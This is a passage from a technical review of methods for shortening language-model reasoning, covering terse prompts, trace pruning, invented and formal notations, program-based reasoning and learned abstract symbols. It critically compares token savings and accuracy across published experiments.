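| Medicine | 291 | 62 | 67.7% | 61.1% |
| All | 227 | 53 | 81.0% | 80.5% |

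The token saving was smallest in maths, at 60%, probably because more of the text was calculation that the model still had to write down. The 6.5-point loss in medicine was measured on only 300 questions, and the smallest model gained a point there, so the loss may be partly chance.

*Dual-Density Inference for Efficient Language Model Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Denser. The model first classifies the question, then reasons in equations, logical symbols or pseudocode, and finally writes the answer in plain English. The table compares Denser with simpler instructions on Qwen3-14B. Tokens and accuracy are averages over eight tests, and the times are for GSM8K only.

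| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy | Seconds per GSM8K problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | – | 69.1% | 58.3 |
| "Be concise" | 54% | 67.9% | 46.7 |
| Common abbreviations | 51% | 67.0% | 61.5 |
| Denser | 59% | 74.4% | 42.1 |

Asking the model to be concise achieved most of the saving. Denser's advantage is in accuracy, and five points is a surprisingly large gain for a change of notation. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to clearer intermediate steps. They didn't fully test whether it came from classifying the question first and writing the answer in a separate step. When they removed the dense notation but kept the other steps, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, so the notation seems to account for much of the gain.

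The time saved on GSM8K was 28%, far less than the share of tokens saved. Abbreviations halved the token count but made the model slower than ordinary reasoning. The token figures cover all eight tests, not just GSM8K, which may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, the mismatch is a reason to measure time directly instead of inferring it from tokens.

### Talking like a caveman

Telling models to write like a caveman, without articles or filler, became popular in 2026. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, tested this on eight models and five sets of questions with increasingly strict instructions, the last of which was to give only the answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

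| What the model may write | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 91.5% | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| No articles, prepositions, conjunctions or modal verbs | 95.6% | 96.3% | 97.4% |
| Only nouns, verbs and numbers | 93.4% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Only nouns and numbers | 88.9% | 95.9% | 93.0% |
| Only the answer | 57.5% | 69.2% | 38.5% |

Although the models may not have followed every instruction exactly, leaving out grammar barely affected their accuracy on these problems, while leaving out the working greatly reduced it. This supports the view that written reasoning helps mainly by storing intermediate results. Full sentences seem to matter more for small models, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 82.4% to 72.3% at the first level of terseness and to 46.9% at the second.

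Some apparent gains on other tests are scoring artifacts. Gemma-4-E4B scored 35 points higher on science and engineering questions when its responses were terse, but the scoring program could find an answer in only 49% of its full-sentence responses, against 88% of its terse ones.

The first level of terseness cut the cost of using GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 on average. Much of the saving came from yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, where the model could shrink its response to little more than the answer. GPT-5.4 became cheaper on only two of the five sets, because most of the output OpenAI bills for is hidden reasoning, which the instruction didn't reliably shorten.

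Adeyemi and colleagues also removed the same kinds of words from the question instead of the response. This saved about 15 input tokens, but most models wrote longer answers, and total cost rose by 3 to 15% on every commercial model except GPT-4o. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 74.4%.

For example, "They add 5 computers to each of 4 rooms" becomes ambiguous without "to", "each" and "of". A model that writes tersely can recover what its shorthand omits by referring back to the full question, but it can't do this if the words were removed from the question itself.

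### Small savings in coding work

The best-known caveman prompt is Caveman, an add-on for coding agents that advertises 65% fewer output tokens. JetBrains' *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026) reports a test of the add-on on 82 tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 5. With the add-on forced on, output fell by only 8.5%, from 592,000 tokens to 542,000. Most of an agent's output is code and commands, which the add-on leaves unchanged, so it shortens only the commentary.

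Quality didn't measurably drop. The terse agent scored higher on 8 tasks, lower on 10 and the same on 64. An early run on ten tasks had suggested a saving of 29.5%, but this disappeared in the larger test.

The cost was even noisier. The runs with the add-on totaled $40.60, against $36.39 without it, because a single task cost $8.29 instead of $0.33. JetBrains attributes this to the task rather than the add-on, since the task had also been unusually expensive in an earlier run without the add-on. It estimates that the add-on typically saves about 10%.

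### The cost of longer instructions

An instruction to write tersely adds input tokens, which most of these experiments don't subtract from the savings. When output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, a 1,000-token instruction lowers the total cost only if it saves more than 200 output tokens each time it is used.

Caveman adds roughly 1,000 to 1,500 input tokens per turn, so when output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, it must save 200 to 300 output tokens to break even. It can easily do that on a long explanation, but not on an agent's one-line comment. Sketch-of-Thought saves 174 output tokens per question on Qwen2.5-32B, which is worth 870 input tokens at the same price ratio. Aytes and colleagues count only the reasoning tokens, so this figure leaves out the prompt. If their prompt, including its examples, were more than 870 tokens longer than an ordinary one,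 the method would cost more than it saved.

Short instructions can save much more than they cost. The ban on filler words adds about 150 input tokens, which cost as much as 30 output tokens, and it shortened the average answer to a causal question from 482 words to 361. Companies often charge less for recently processed input, so an instruction repeated across requests needs to save even fewer output tokens to break even.

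A longer prompt adds little to the waiting time, so one that shortens the output can make the answer arrive sooner even if it costs more than it saves.

### Pruning reasoning traces

Training a model to be terse avoids the need for long instructions. TokenSkip, which Heming Xia and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a smaller network to score each token's importance in ordinary reasoning traces, then deletes the lowest-scoring tokens. The model then trains on the pruned traces, along with a setting for the share of tokens to keep. Xia and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-14B used 40% fewer tokens on GSM8K while losing less than 0.4 points of accuracy, though the original traces were already short, at about 313 tokens.

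In *Towards Efficient Large Language Reasoning Models via Extreme-Ratio Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) rebuilt TokenSkip for Qwen3-1.7B, which writes much longer traces, and compared it with their own method, Extra-CoT. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

| Method | Share of tokens to keep | Tokens written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 1,675 | 64.2% |
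| TokenSkip | 100% | 1,696 | 54.4% |
| TokenSkip | 60% | 1,517 | 47.4% |
| TokenSkip | 20% | 660 | 23.4% |
| Extra-CoT | 100% | 1,698 | 64.0% |
| Extra-CoT | 60% | 1,304 | 59.6% |
| Extra-CoT | 20% | 481 | 47.8% |
| Extra-CoT with reward training | Model decides | 452 | 64.8% |

At the strictest setting, TokenSkip lost 41 points on MATH-500 and 28 on GSM8K. Shorter traces can't explain about 10 of the points lost on MATH-500, because the model lost them even at the setting that keeps every token. At the 60% setting, its traces were still 90% of the original length.

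Tang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to make TokenSkip perform well. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found TokenSkip far more effective on Qwen3-14B, where it used 53.5% fewer tokens than ordinary reasoning and was more accurate. But they used a setting that should remove only a tenth of the tokens, so the 53.5% reduction is hard to interpret.

Pruning can also make a trace ambiguous. One trace pruned by the general-purpose scoring network contains "substituting k - 3 gives X 2". The original presumably had "k = −3" and "X = 2", but without the equals sign the first expression looks like a subtraction. Extra-CoT keeps or deletes each formula as a whole. It also gives the scoring network the question as input, so that the scores can reflect which parts of the trace matter.

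These changes recovered much of the lost accuracy. Tang and colleagues recovered the rest with a final stage of training that rewarded the model for correct answers, with a bonus for reaching them at a stricter setting. The resulting model wrote about as many tokens as Extra-CoT at the 20% setting but was 17 points more accurate. A short trace can therefore be enough for these problems, but deleting words from a long trace is a poor way to produce one.

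Longer traces remain harder to shorten without losing accuracy. Tang and colleagues also tested Extra-CoT on Pangu-Embedded-7B, which averages 5,511 tokens on MATH-500. Accuracy fell from 77.2% to 74.6% when they cut the average to 3,755 tokens, and to 66.0% when they cut it to 2,822.

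## Experiments with invented and machine-checkable notations

Some researchers go beyond terse English and have models read or write notations built for reasoning, including shorthands that the models invent themselves. These notations can save many tokens, but the best-known experiments checked only the final answers, not the steps. Machine-checkable notations vary widely in length. Short programs often take fewer tokens than English reasoning, while formal proofs are usually several times longer than the proofs people write.

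### Natural language as a bottleneck

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* that models often have enough knowledge to solve a problem but fail because ordinary language is a poor way to present it. They arrange notations in four levels.

| Level | What the notation adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A description in English |
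| 1 | Less ambiguity | A form with fixed fields |
| 2 | Logical rules | Program code or mathematics |
| 3 | A formal model of a whole subject | Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs |

A numerical weather model, at an estimated 10¹⁴ bits, has been compared with a forecast in words, at about 100 bits, to show how much English leaves out. But the forecast is short because most people only want to know whether it will rain. A much longer English text could list the temperature at every point on the map.

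Their theory treats a notation L as a translation of questions and answers. If π is the model, the system computes L⁻¹πL. It translates the question into the notation, runs the model on it, and translates the answer back. The best notation brings the result closest to the correct answers.

The theory assumes that every L is an isomorphism, so each question has exactly one expression in the notation and each expression stands for exactly one question. This rules out both loss of meaning and ambiguity in every language, including English, although the paper elsewhere describes English as ambiguous. The theory could help explain why a model handles one lossless notation better than another, but it can't settle whether an unambiguous language expresses less, because it assumes that every language can express every question.

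### One circuit described in fifteen ways

Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 100 questions about logic circuits. Each circuit had 5 or 6 inputs and 12 to 16 gates, which combine 0s and 1s by simple rules (an AND gate outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1). The model had to count how many of the circuit's outputs would change if one input flipped. A program generated the circuits, computed the answers and described every circuit in 15 notations that were meant to be equivalent.

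The table shows nine of them. The token counts are for Qwen3-32B.

| Notation | Tokens in the question | Tokens written | Accuracy, Qwen3-32B | Accuracy, GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean formula | 253 | 1,062 | 100% | 100% |
| Gates grouped by layer | 469 | 1,361 | 95% | 99% |
| Netlist (engineers' list of gates) | 535 | 1,482 | 93% | 100% |
| English | 949 | 1,360 | 89% | 100% |
| Compact gate notation | 372 | 1,366 | 84% | 85% |
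| Dependency chain | 417 | 1,574 | 74% | 79% |
| Reverse Polish notation | 274 | 1,348 | 71% | 72% |
| Connection matrix | 1,988 | 1,776 | 28% | 33% |
| Signal trace | 423 | 1,313 | 13% | 20% |

Results vary widely, but English does well. Yang and colleagues made the English version very repetitive to highlight the limits of natural language, yet GPT-5-chat still answered every question correctly and wrote only 22% more tokens than it did for the Boolean formulas. They report a nearly fourfold difference, which roughly matches the difference in question length but not in response length.

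The Boolean formulas also had an unfair advantage because the program that wrote them had already done part of the circuit analysis. In the published example, the formula for one output contains "IN_3 ∨ ¬IN_3" ("input 3 or not input 3"), which is always 1, so a model can tell almost at once that flipping input 3 changes nothing. With the netlist, it would have to trace input 3 through several gates to find this out. The formulas also leave out four of the sixteen gates because those gates affect neither output.

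Several of the low-scoring notations turn out not to be equivalent to the others:

- Compact gate notation writes NOT, NAND and NOR all as "N". A gate with one input must be NOT, but given the inputs 1 and 0, NAND outputs 1 and NOR outputs 0, and the reader can't tell which is meant.
- Reverse Polish notation puts each gate after its inputs and drops the brackets. This works only if the reader knows how many inputs each gate takes, and here most types of gate can take two or three.
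- The dependency chain writes a NOT gate as "NOT(¬x)", which literally negates x twice.
- The signal trace records steps such as "OR(101) → 1" without saying where the three values came from. Nobody could work out from this what would happen if an input flipped.

So the range from 13% to 100% overstates how much notation matters when the content is the same. The range is better evidence that a notation does harm when it drops information the context doesn't supply. Stating the question in compact gate notation takes 30% fewer tokens than stating it as a netlist, but GPT-5-chat scored 15 points lower with the compact notation.

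Yang and colleagues also compared the model's internal vectors for the same circuits in different notations. They found a separate cluster for each notation and take this as evidence that the notation shapes the reasoning. But the clusters were just as distinct in the vectors that enter the first layer, before the network had done any reasoning, so the clusters may only reflect differences in the text.

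### ORION's symbolic steps

The circuit experiment changed the language of the question, while *ORION* (Tanmay, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) changed the language of the reasoning. Its notation, Mentalese, is named after the symbolic language that the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued people think in.

Each step consists of an operator, a colon and a mathematical expression, and ends with a semicolon. The operators include SET, which introduces an unknown; EQ, which states an equation; and CASE, SOLVE, CALC and ANS. The rules forbid natural language and unnecessary steps, and every trace must end in a single ANS.

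The paper's example uses a clock puzzle. At six o'clock the hands are 180 degrees apart, and the minute hand gains 5.5 degrees a minute on the hour hand. How many minutes pass between the two times before seven when the hands are 110 degrees apart? Here is part of the trace.

| Step | What it means |
|---|---|
| EQ: abs(180 − 5.5w) = 110 | After w minutes, the hands are 110 degrees apart |
| CASE1: 180 − 5.5w = 110 | The minute hand is still behind |
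| SOLVE1: w = 70 / 5.5 | This happens about 12.7 minutes past six |
| CASE2: 180 − 5.5w = −110 | The minute hand is now ahead |
| SOLVE2: w = 290 / 5.5 | This happens about 52.7 minutes past six |
| DIFF: t = w2 − w1 = 40 | The answer is 40 minutes |

The trace never mentions a clock, so a reader needs the question to know what w stands for.

Given the correct answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote solutions in this notation to about 40,000 maths problems. Tanmay and colleagues fine-tuned two 1.5-billion-parameter models to imitate these solutions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and a program rewards the successful ones.

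One version of the reward, called SLPO, favours short solutions. When several attempts are correct and differ in length, a correct attempt of length L receives

R = 1 + 0.1 × (L_max − L) / (L_max − L_min)

where L_max and L_min are the lengths of the longest and shortest correct attempts. If the correct attempts have 200, 300 and 600 tokens, they earn 1.1, 1.075 and 1. A single correct attempt earns 1 however long it is, so the model never loses reward for reasoning at length when only a long solution works.

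The table shows averages over six sets of maths problems for the stronger of the two models, DeepScaleR.

| Training | Tokens written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4,678 | 48.7% |
| Fine-tuning on Mentalese | 121 | 13.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then SLPO | 850 | 43.0% |
| SLPO only | 2,129 | 46.7% |

Tanmay and colleagues report that fine-tuning alone lowered scores by an average of 35.5 points. They suggest that the strict format left the model no room to stop, recheck a step and try again. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss.

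The paper's main claim is that its models use 4 to 16 times fewer tokens while keeping 90 to 98% of the baseline's accuracy. That baseline is a weaker model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Compared with its own starting model, the final model in the table keeps 88% of the accuracy with 5.5 times fewer tokens. The comparison also limited every response to about 8,000 tokens. On a set of law school admission questions, the baseline's average length was exactly 8,192 tokens, so it apparently never finished an answer. The limit may have lowered the baseline's accuracy, and the results don't show how many tokens the baseline would have used without it.

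It's also unclear how much of the saving is due to the notation. In one example from the paper, several models try to find the smallest cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. The starting model wrote 1,512 tokens, and the fine-tuned model wrote 122 tokens of Mentalese. After SLPO, the model wrote 351 tokens in short English sentences, such as "Let me denote the perfect cube as k^3." In this sample at least, the final model no longer used the notation but still wrote much less than the starting model.

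A limit on length during training helped create that habit. When Tanmay and colleagues allowed responses of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the models drifted back to long reasoning, so the researchers set the limit at about 1,000 or 2,000. Mentalese did make training more practical. Shorter attempts made it 7 to 10 times cheaper, and training eventually collapsed when the models were rewarded for brevity without the fine-tuning stage.

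### Shorthands that models invent

People designed Mentalese. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, let models design the notation. Their method, CLSR (Communicative Language Symbolism Routing), leaves the model's weights unchanged and works by trial and selection:

1. The model sees worked examples and invents about 100 shorthands, each with a list of symbols, a grammar and rules for use.
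2. It solves new problems in each shorthand.
3. The software keeps the solutions that are correct and use the fewest tokens.
4. The model sees these solutions, along with the shorthands that produced them, and refines or combines the shorthands. The best ones also survive unchanged.

By default, the cycle produces five generations. When a user asks a question, the same model routes it by reading short descriptions of the shorthands and choosing whether to use one, take a vote among several, or use several in turn. In one example, a 10-newton force pulls a 2-kilogram mass. A physics shorthand produces a = F/m, and an algebra shorthand then fills in the numbers.

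The invented symbols are mostly English abbreviations and ordinary mathematical notation, unlike the abstract tokens that other researchers train models to use. One shorthand writes A for "assume" and D for "define". The examples in another use "At" for the area of a triangle and for the area of a trapezoid, which is ambiguous but harmless as long as the formula follows.

The table shows results for Qwen3-32B. GPQA is a set of expert-level science questions.

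| Test | Tokens, ordinary reasoning | Tokens, CLSR | Accuracy, ordinary reasoning | Accuracy, CLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 216 | 91 | 91.3% | 91.6% |
| MATH-500 | 845 | 206 | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| GPQA | 983 | 209 | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| AIME 2021–24 | 4,572 | 2,038 | 46.8% | 45.2% |

According to the plain-language summary of *When LLMs Develop Languages* at ICML, a machine learning conference, the method uses about three to six times fewer tokens. But in the paper's main results, which cover four models on seven tests, the reduction ranges from 1.6 to 5 times, and fewer than half of the results reach three times. The largest loss of accuracy was on AIME, where a model trained to reason at length fell from 86.2% to 82.5%.

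CLSR did better than fixed shorthand. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B used 278 tokens and reached 83.8% accuracy with the three styles of Sketch-of-Thought, compared with 206 tokens and 89.4% with CLSR. Shorthands invented by one model don't transfer perfectly to another. When Qwen3-8B used shorthands that the smaller Qwen3-4B had invented, its score on MATH-500 fell from 86.8% to 81.8%.

These token counts leave out the input. The model has to read a description of the shorthand before using it, and that description takes 500 to 2,000 tokens. Reading it adds little delay. In Pei and colleagues' measurements, processing a prompt of 2,048 tokens took 0.28 seconds, about as long as generating 22 tokens.

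The effect on price can be much larger. Output tokens usually cost five times as much as input tokens, so the 125 output tokens saved on a GSM8K problem offset only 625 extra input tokens, and a long description would cancel the saving. On MATH-500, the saving offsets about 3,200. Pei and colleagues point out that a service can store the descriptions and reuse them cheaply. On that assumption, they put the full cost of a MATH-500 problem for Qwen3-8B at the equivalent of 283 output tokens, against 890 for ordinary reasoning. Inventing the shorthands also took several days on eight graphics cards, which makes sense only for a service that answers many similar questions.

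### A lower bound that allows almost anything

Pei and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of tokens that any notation needs. If x is the question, Y the answer, N the number of possible answers and δ the share of answers that may be wrong, then

average tokens ≥ [H(Y | x) − h(δ) − δ log₂(N − 1)] / κ

H(Y | x) is the uncertainty about the answer given the question, h(δ) is the entropy of a right-or-wrong outcome that is wrong with probability δ, and κ is the most information about the answer that one token can carry. If the numerator is negative, the bound is zero.

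An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If all 1,000 are equally likely and the model may be wrong 10% of the time, the numerator is 9.97 − 0.47 − 1.00 = 8.5 bits. A token from Qwen's vocabulary can carry up to 17.2 bits, so the bound is about half a token. Taken literally, the bound is zero, because a maths question has only one correct answer and no uncertainty remains once the question is known.

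The bound is therefore correct but reveals little about reasoning, because it counts the tokens needed to state an answer rather than those needed to find one. The theorems about serial steps come closer to the real limit because they concern what a model can compute between one token and the next.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Tanmay and colleagues define a valid Mentalese trace as one that could be executed, but they report no program that executes it. Their training program compares only the final answer with the known one. CLSR's notation also looks checkable, but its software checks only the format of the router's plan and whether the final answer is correct, without running the steps.

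In one of CLSR's published examples, the written calculation does not produce the answer given. The task is to count the ways to seat eight people at a round table so that no two of three particular people sit next to each other. The shorthand trace multiplies (8 − 1)!, (8 − 3 − 1)! and (8 − 3), then gives the correct answer, 1,440. But the product is 5,040 × 24 × 5 = 604,800. The model must have reached 1,440 some other way, and a program that ran the trace would have exposed the mismatch. CLSR selects for short solutions that end in the right answer, so it can reward traces like this one.

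A published sample from the Mentalese training data has the opposite problem. In the question, three classes have 11, 8 and 9 students entering a contest, so the total is 28. The trace printed below it subtracts the sum of the five odd numbers from 991 to 999 from 5,000 and answers 25. The paper may have printed the wrong trace. Each step is correct arithmetic, so a program that ran the steps would accept the trace. Only a comparison with the question or the known answer reveals the mistake.

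### Programs are often short

In Program of Thoughts and PAL, two methods introduced in 2022, the model writes a program and a computer runs it to get the answer. Pei and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary reasoning on Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Tokens, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Tokens, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 248 | 91.6% | 905 | 87.8% |
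| Program of Thoughts | 113 | 92.1% | 375 | 88.1% |
| PAL | 148 | 92.5% | 422 | 88.6% |
| CLSR | 90 | 92.8% | 257 | 86.8% |

Programs used 40 to 59% fewer tokens than ordinary reasoning and were slightly more accurate. CLSR used even fewer tokens but was less accurate on MATH-500.

A program can be short because it describes work that the computer then does. One AIME problem asks for the average of all three-digit palindromes, numbers such as 383 that read the same backwards. Two lines of Python are enough:

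`p = [n for n in range(100, 1000) if n // 100 == n % 10]`

`print(sum(p) / len(p))`

The computer tests 900 numbers, averages the 90 palindromes and prints 550.0, without the model using tokens to write out those steps. In the same way, a few lines of code could track five cups through a million shuffles, with the computer still performing the shuffles one after another.

This works only for problems that a program can solve. Pei and colleagues give no program results for GPQA, where the difficulty is often knowing the science. They also prove that a model using invented shorthands could match any such program without running it, if the model could reliably imitate the computer. They acknowledge that the imitation may fail for long, exact calculations, where a program helps most.

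### Formal proofs are usually long

Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle, Mizar and Metamath check every step of a mathematical proof. Formal proofs written for them are longer than ordinary ones, and mathematicians measure the extra length with the de Bruijn factor, the size of the formal proof divided by the size of the ordinary one. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) calls this measure highly inexact, because mathematicians vary greatly in the amount of detail they write. Projects also use different units to measure size.

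| Subject | Proof assistant | Formal ÷ written | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the real numbers (1977) | AUTOMATH | 6.4 | Stored expressions |
| Ordinal partitions | Isabelle | 20 or more | Lines |
| Infinite series (three sets of results) | Isabelle | 13, 21 and 25 | Lines |
| Dirichlet's theorem on primes | Metamath | about 20 | Compressed size |
| Prime number theorem | Metamath | about 8 | Compressed size |
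| First-order logic | Mizar | 5.4 | Bytes |
| Tensor networks | Lean | 2.7 | Lines |
| A case of the union-closed conjecture | Isabelle | below 1 | Overall size |

The first two figures come from the paper on ordinal partitions, which gives 3 to 6 as the range that others report. Proofs grow mainly because they must include steps for the checker that a reader would fill in. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) says the series results grew so much because the published proofs left out many intermediate arguments. *On a density conjecture about unit fractions* (2021) describes a Lean proof of 9,255 lines. Perhaps the most tedious part was proving facts that any mathematician would see after a moment's thought, such as estimates that hold for all large enough numbers.

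The Metamath figures are estimates from *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016). They are high partly because Metamath records every inference in full, while an Isabelle file can contain instructions for the software to find some of the steps itself.

This also helps explain the one proof that was shorter than the original. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) needed only 240 lines, although 53 of them prove things that the original paper didn't. Isabelle's library already contained the background theory, and its automatic search filled in many routine steps. Both acted as context, so the text could leave out what they supplied.

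People use context in the same way when they turn a formal proof back into a paper. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) presents a theorem that an AI system proved and checked in Lean. It explains that mathematicians can condense such a proof dramatically because they share standard arguments and a history that a Lean proof can't rely on.

Some of the extra length of formal proofs is repetition. *A simplified framework for first-order languages and its formalization in Mizar* (2012) found that its formal text was 5.4 times as long as the written version, but only 3.3 times as long after both were compressed with an ordinary file compressor. Single tokens for common formal phrases might therefore shorten formal proofs more than they shorten English. Most of the remaining difference is probably detail that a human reader would supply. None of these projects counted tokens, and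 a tokenizer built mainly from English text would probably make the formal versions even longer by comparison.

A checkable notation is therefore dense when the computer carries out the steps, as in a program, and long when the writer has to write them out, as in most proofs.

### A checker can't choose the meaning

A proof assistant checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses what the writer meant. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), the source of the tensor network figure above, reports cases in which AI agents produced valid proofs of statements that no longer matched the intended ones. The project relied on people to catch these cases by reading the statements for their mathematical meaning.

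Such drift can occur in many places in a large project. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) examines the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, whose written proof has about 13,000 words and 17 labelled statements. The Lean version has at least 910 declarations (named definitions and results). The paper argues that whether a formal proof corresponds to the written one is an empirical question.

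The ambiguous sentence "A key opens every door" has two translations in logical notation, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Meaning | Formula | Is one key enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A single master key opens all the doors | ∃k ∀d Opens(k, d) | Yes |
| Each door has some key that opens it | ∀d ∃k Opens(k, d) | Not necessarily |

Lean would accept either formula as well-formed. If the translator picks the first, Lean will also accept a proof that the guard needs only one key. But if the building has three doors with three different locks, the caretaker meant the second formula, and a guard with one key will get stuck at the second door. The proof itself has no error, and Lean can't detect the mistranslation because it checks the proof against the formula, not the caretaker's sentence.

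A model could reduce this risk by working through both meanings, asking the caretaker, or translating the formula back into English for someone to read. All three take extra tokens, and the last two depend on ordinary language again.

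## Experiments with learned symbols and continuous vectors

The shorthands models invented were mostly abbreviations and ordinary mathematics, so a patient reader could follow them. In other experiments, models learned to reason in symbols that mean nothing in any human language, or in vectors that nobody can read as text. Learned symbols cut responses to about a tenth of their length on one maths test with little loss of accuracy, though the training method seems to explain much of that. Vectors could in theory hold several possibilities at once, but models that first learned ordinary language mostly don't use them that way.

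### Teaching a model 64 new symbols

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, added 64 abstract tokens to the vocabularies of existing models. In their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the model reads a question, writes a sequence of at most 128 of these tokens, and then answers in ordinary language. While the model writes the sequence, the software blocks every other token except the marker that ends it.

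The new symbols mean nothing to the model at first, so training starts with a warm-up of three rounds. Each round has two stages:

1. **Learning from written solutions.** The training text contains a question, a written solution, a string of symbols and an answer, in that order. The network can use the written solution when it processes the symbols, but an attention mask hides the solution when it predicts the answer. Anything the solution contributes to the answer therefore has to pass through the symbols' positions.
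2. **Self-distillation.** The model sees only the question and writes its own symbols. It then trains on those symbols followed by the correct answer, so it learns to manage without a written solution.

In the first round the symbols are random, so only the vectors that the network computes at their positions can carry information about the solution. From the second round on, the model chooses the symbols.

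Reinforcement learning follows the warm-up. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, scores the answers from 0 to 10, and training favours the symbols and answers that score above the average for the same question.

### Results with Qwen3-8B

The table compares this method with the same model trained on written reasoning, also with reinforcement learning. The token counts include the answer.

| Test | Tokens, written | Tokens, symbols | Score, written | Score, symbols |
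|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1,671 | 144 | 92.6% | 90.8% |
| GPQA (expert science) | 1,382 | 174 | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 735 | 171 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 496 | 225 | 58.4% | 60.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 9,343 | 3,438 | 25.6% | 24.4% |

On MATH-500, the model with symbols solved nine fewer of the 500 problems than the model without them and wrote 11.6 times fewer tokens. The larger Qwen3-32B did about as well with symbols as without (94.6% against 95.0%) and wrote 11 times fewer tokens.

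AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's response to a reference response. The symbols scored 2.4 points higher, but many of the benchmark's requests need little reasoning. One published example asks for a text message apologising for a forgotten birthday. Before reinforcement learning, training on written reasoning had improved the score by only 2.1 points over training on answers alone, so there was little reasoning for the symbols to replace.

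The AIME result is even weaker evidence about the symbols. A trace has at most 128 of them, so at least 3,310 of the 3,438 tokens must be in the answer, where the model can still reason in words. Before this training, the model already scored 23.3% with 3,981 tokens. The scores correspond to 21 correct attempts out of 90 for the original model, 22 with the symbols and 23 with written reasoning, so the differences could easily be chance.

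Qwen3-8B also has a thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Ramji and colleagues switched this mode off for every method to keep the comparison even, so the written reasoning in the table is weaker than the best models can do. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, solved 66% of AIME 2025 problems in Ahuja and colleagues' experiments. The symbols may be a good substitute for moderately long reasoning on moderately hard problems, but these results don't show that they could replace the long traces models write for hard ones.

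### Do the symbols do the work?

Each of the 64 symbols can carry at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so a full trace of 128 symbols carries at most 768 bits. But when the network generates the answer, it also gets information from the vectors computed at each symbol's position, which can hold intermediate results derived from the question. In this respect the symbols resemble filler tokens, which give a network more room for parallel computation.

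The 6 bits do matter for serial work, because a model can pass a result from its top layer back to the bottom only through the symbol it chooses. Recording one of the 120 orders of five cups takes 6.9 bits, so the model would need two symbols for each order.

Other methods in the same experiment help to separate the symbols from the training. The table shows Qwen3-8B on MATH-500.

| Method | Tokens | Accuracy |
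|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,205 | 82.4% |
| Pause tokens | 142 | 78.6% |
| Training on answers only | 394 | 85.8% |
| Stepwise internalisation | 169 | 88.6% |
| Symbols, warm-up only | 173 | 88.0% |
| Symbols, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 144 | 90.8% |
| Written reasoning | 1,522 | 89.8% |
| Written reasoning and reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 92.6% |

Stepwise internalisation gradually deletes the written steps from the training examples until only the answer is left. The trained model writes no reasoning trace, but it scored slightly higher than the model with symbols did before reinforcement learning. With the smaller Qwen3-4B and Granite models, the versions with symbols scored higher, by 1.6 and 2.0 points respectively.

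Reinforcement learning then raised the score with symbols by 2.8 points, the same gain as with written reasoning. Ramji and colleagues don't report results for stepwise internalisation followed by reinforcement learning. If stepwise internalisation also gained 2.8 points, it would match the score with symbols on this test without using any.

The 12-point lead over pause tokens is also hard to attribute to the symbols, because the pause-token model apparently didn't get the same warm-up. A better comparison varies only the number of different symbols, from 1 to 512. With one symbol, the trace is the same symbol repeated. Scores rose as the vocabulary grew towards 64 symbols, then levelled off or fell slightly. So the choice of symbol seems to help, although training a model to reason without words accounts for much of the result.

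### Is it a language?

Ramji and colleagues describe the symbols as an abstract reasoning language. They cite tests of order and length and a count of how often the model uses each symbol.

Shuffling the symbols before the model answered lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the original model. Shuffling the lines of written reasoning lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 81.6%. The order of the symbols therefore affects the model's answers, and it had a larger effect after reinforcement learning than before. But a network may also do badly because it was never trained on shuffled traces. Giving the model the symbols it wrote for a different problem would be a more informative test. If that lowered accuracy no more than shuffling did, the symbols probably contain little information about the particular problem.

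Cutting the trace to 32 symbols lowered accuracy to 84.6%, while cutting written reasoning to 32 tokens lowered it to 80.8%. The comparison is uneven because 32 symbols are at least a quarter of a symbol trace, while 32 tokens are a tiny part of a written one. Even with almost no written reasoning, the model still solved four problems in five, presumably because it can do some of the reasoning in its answer.

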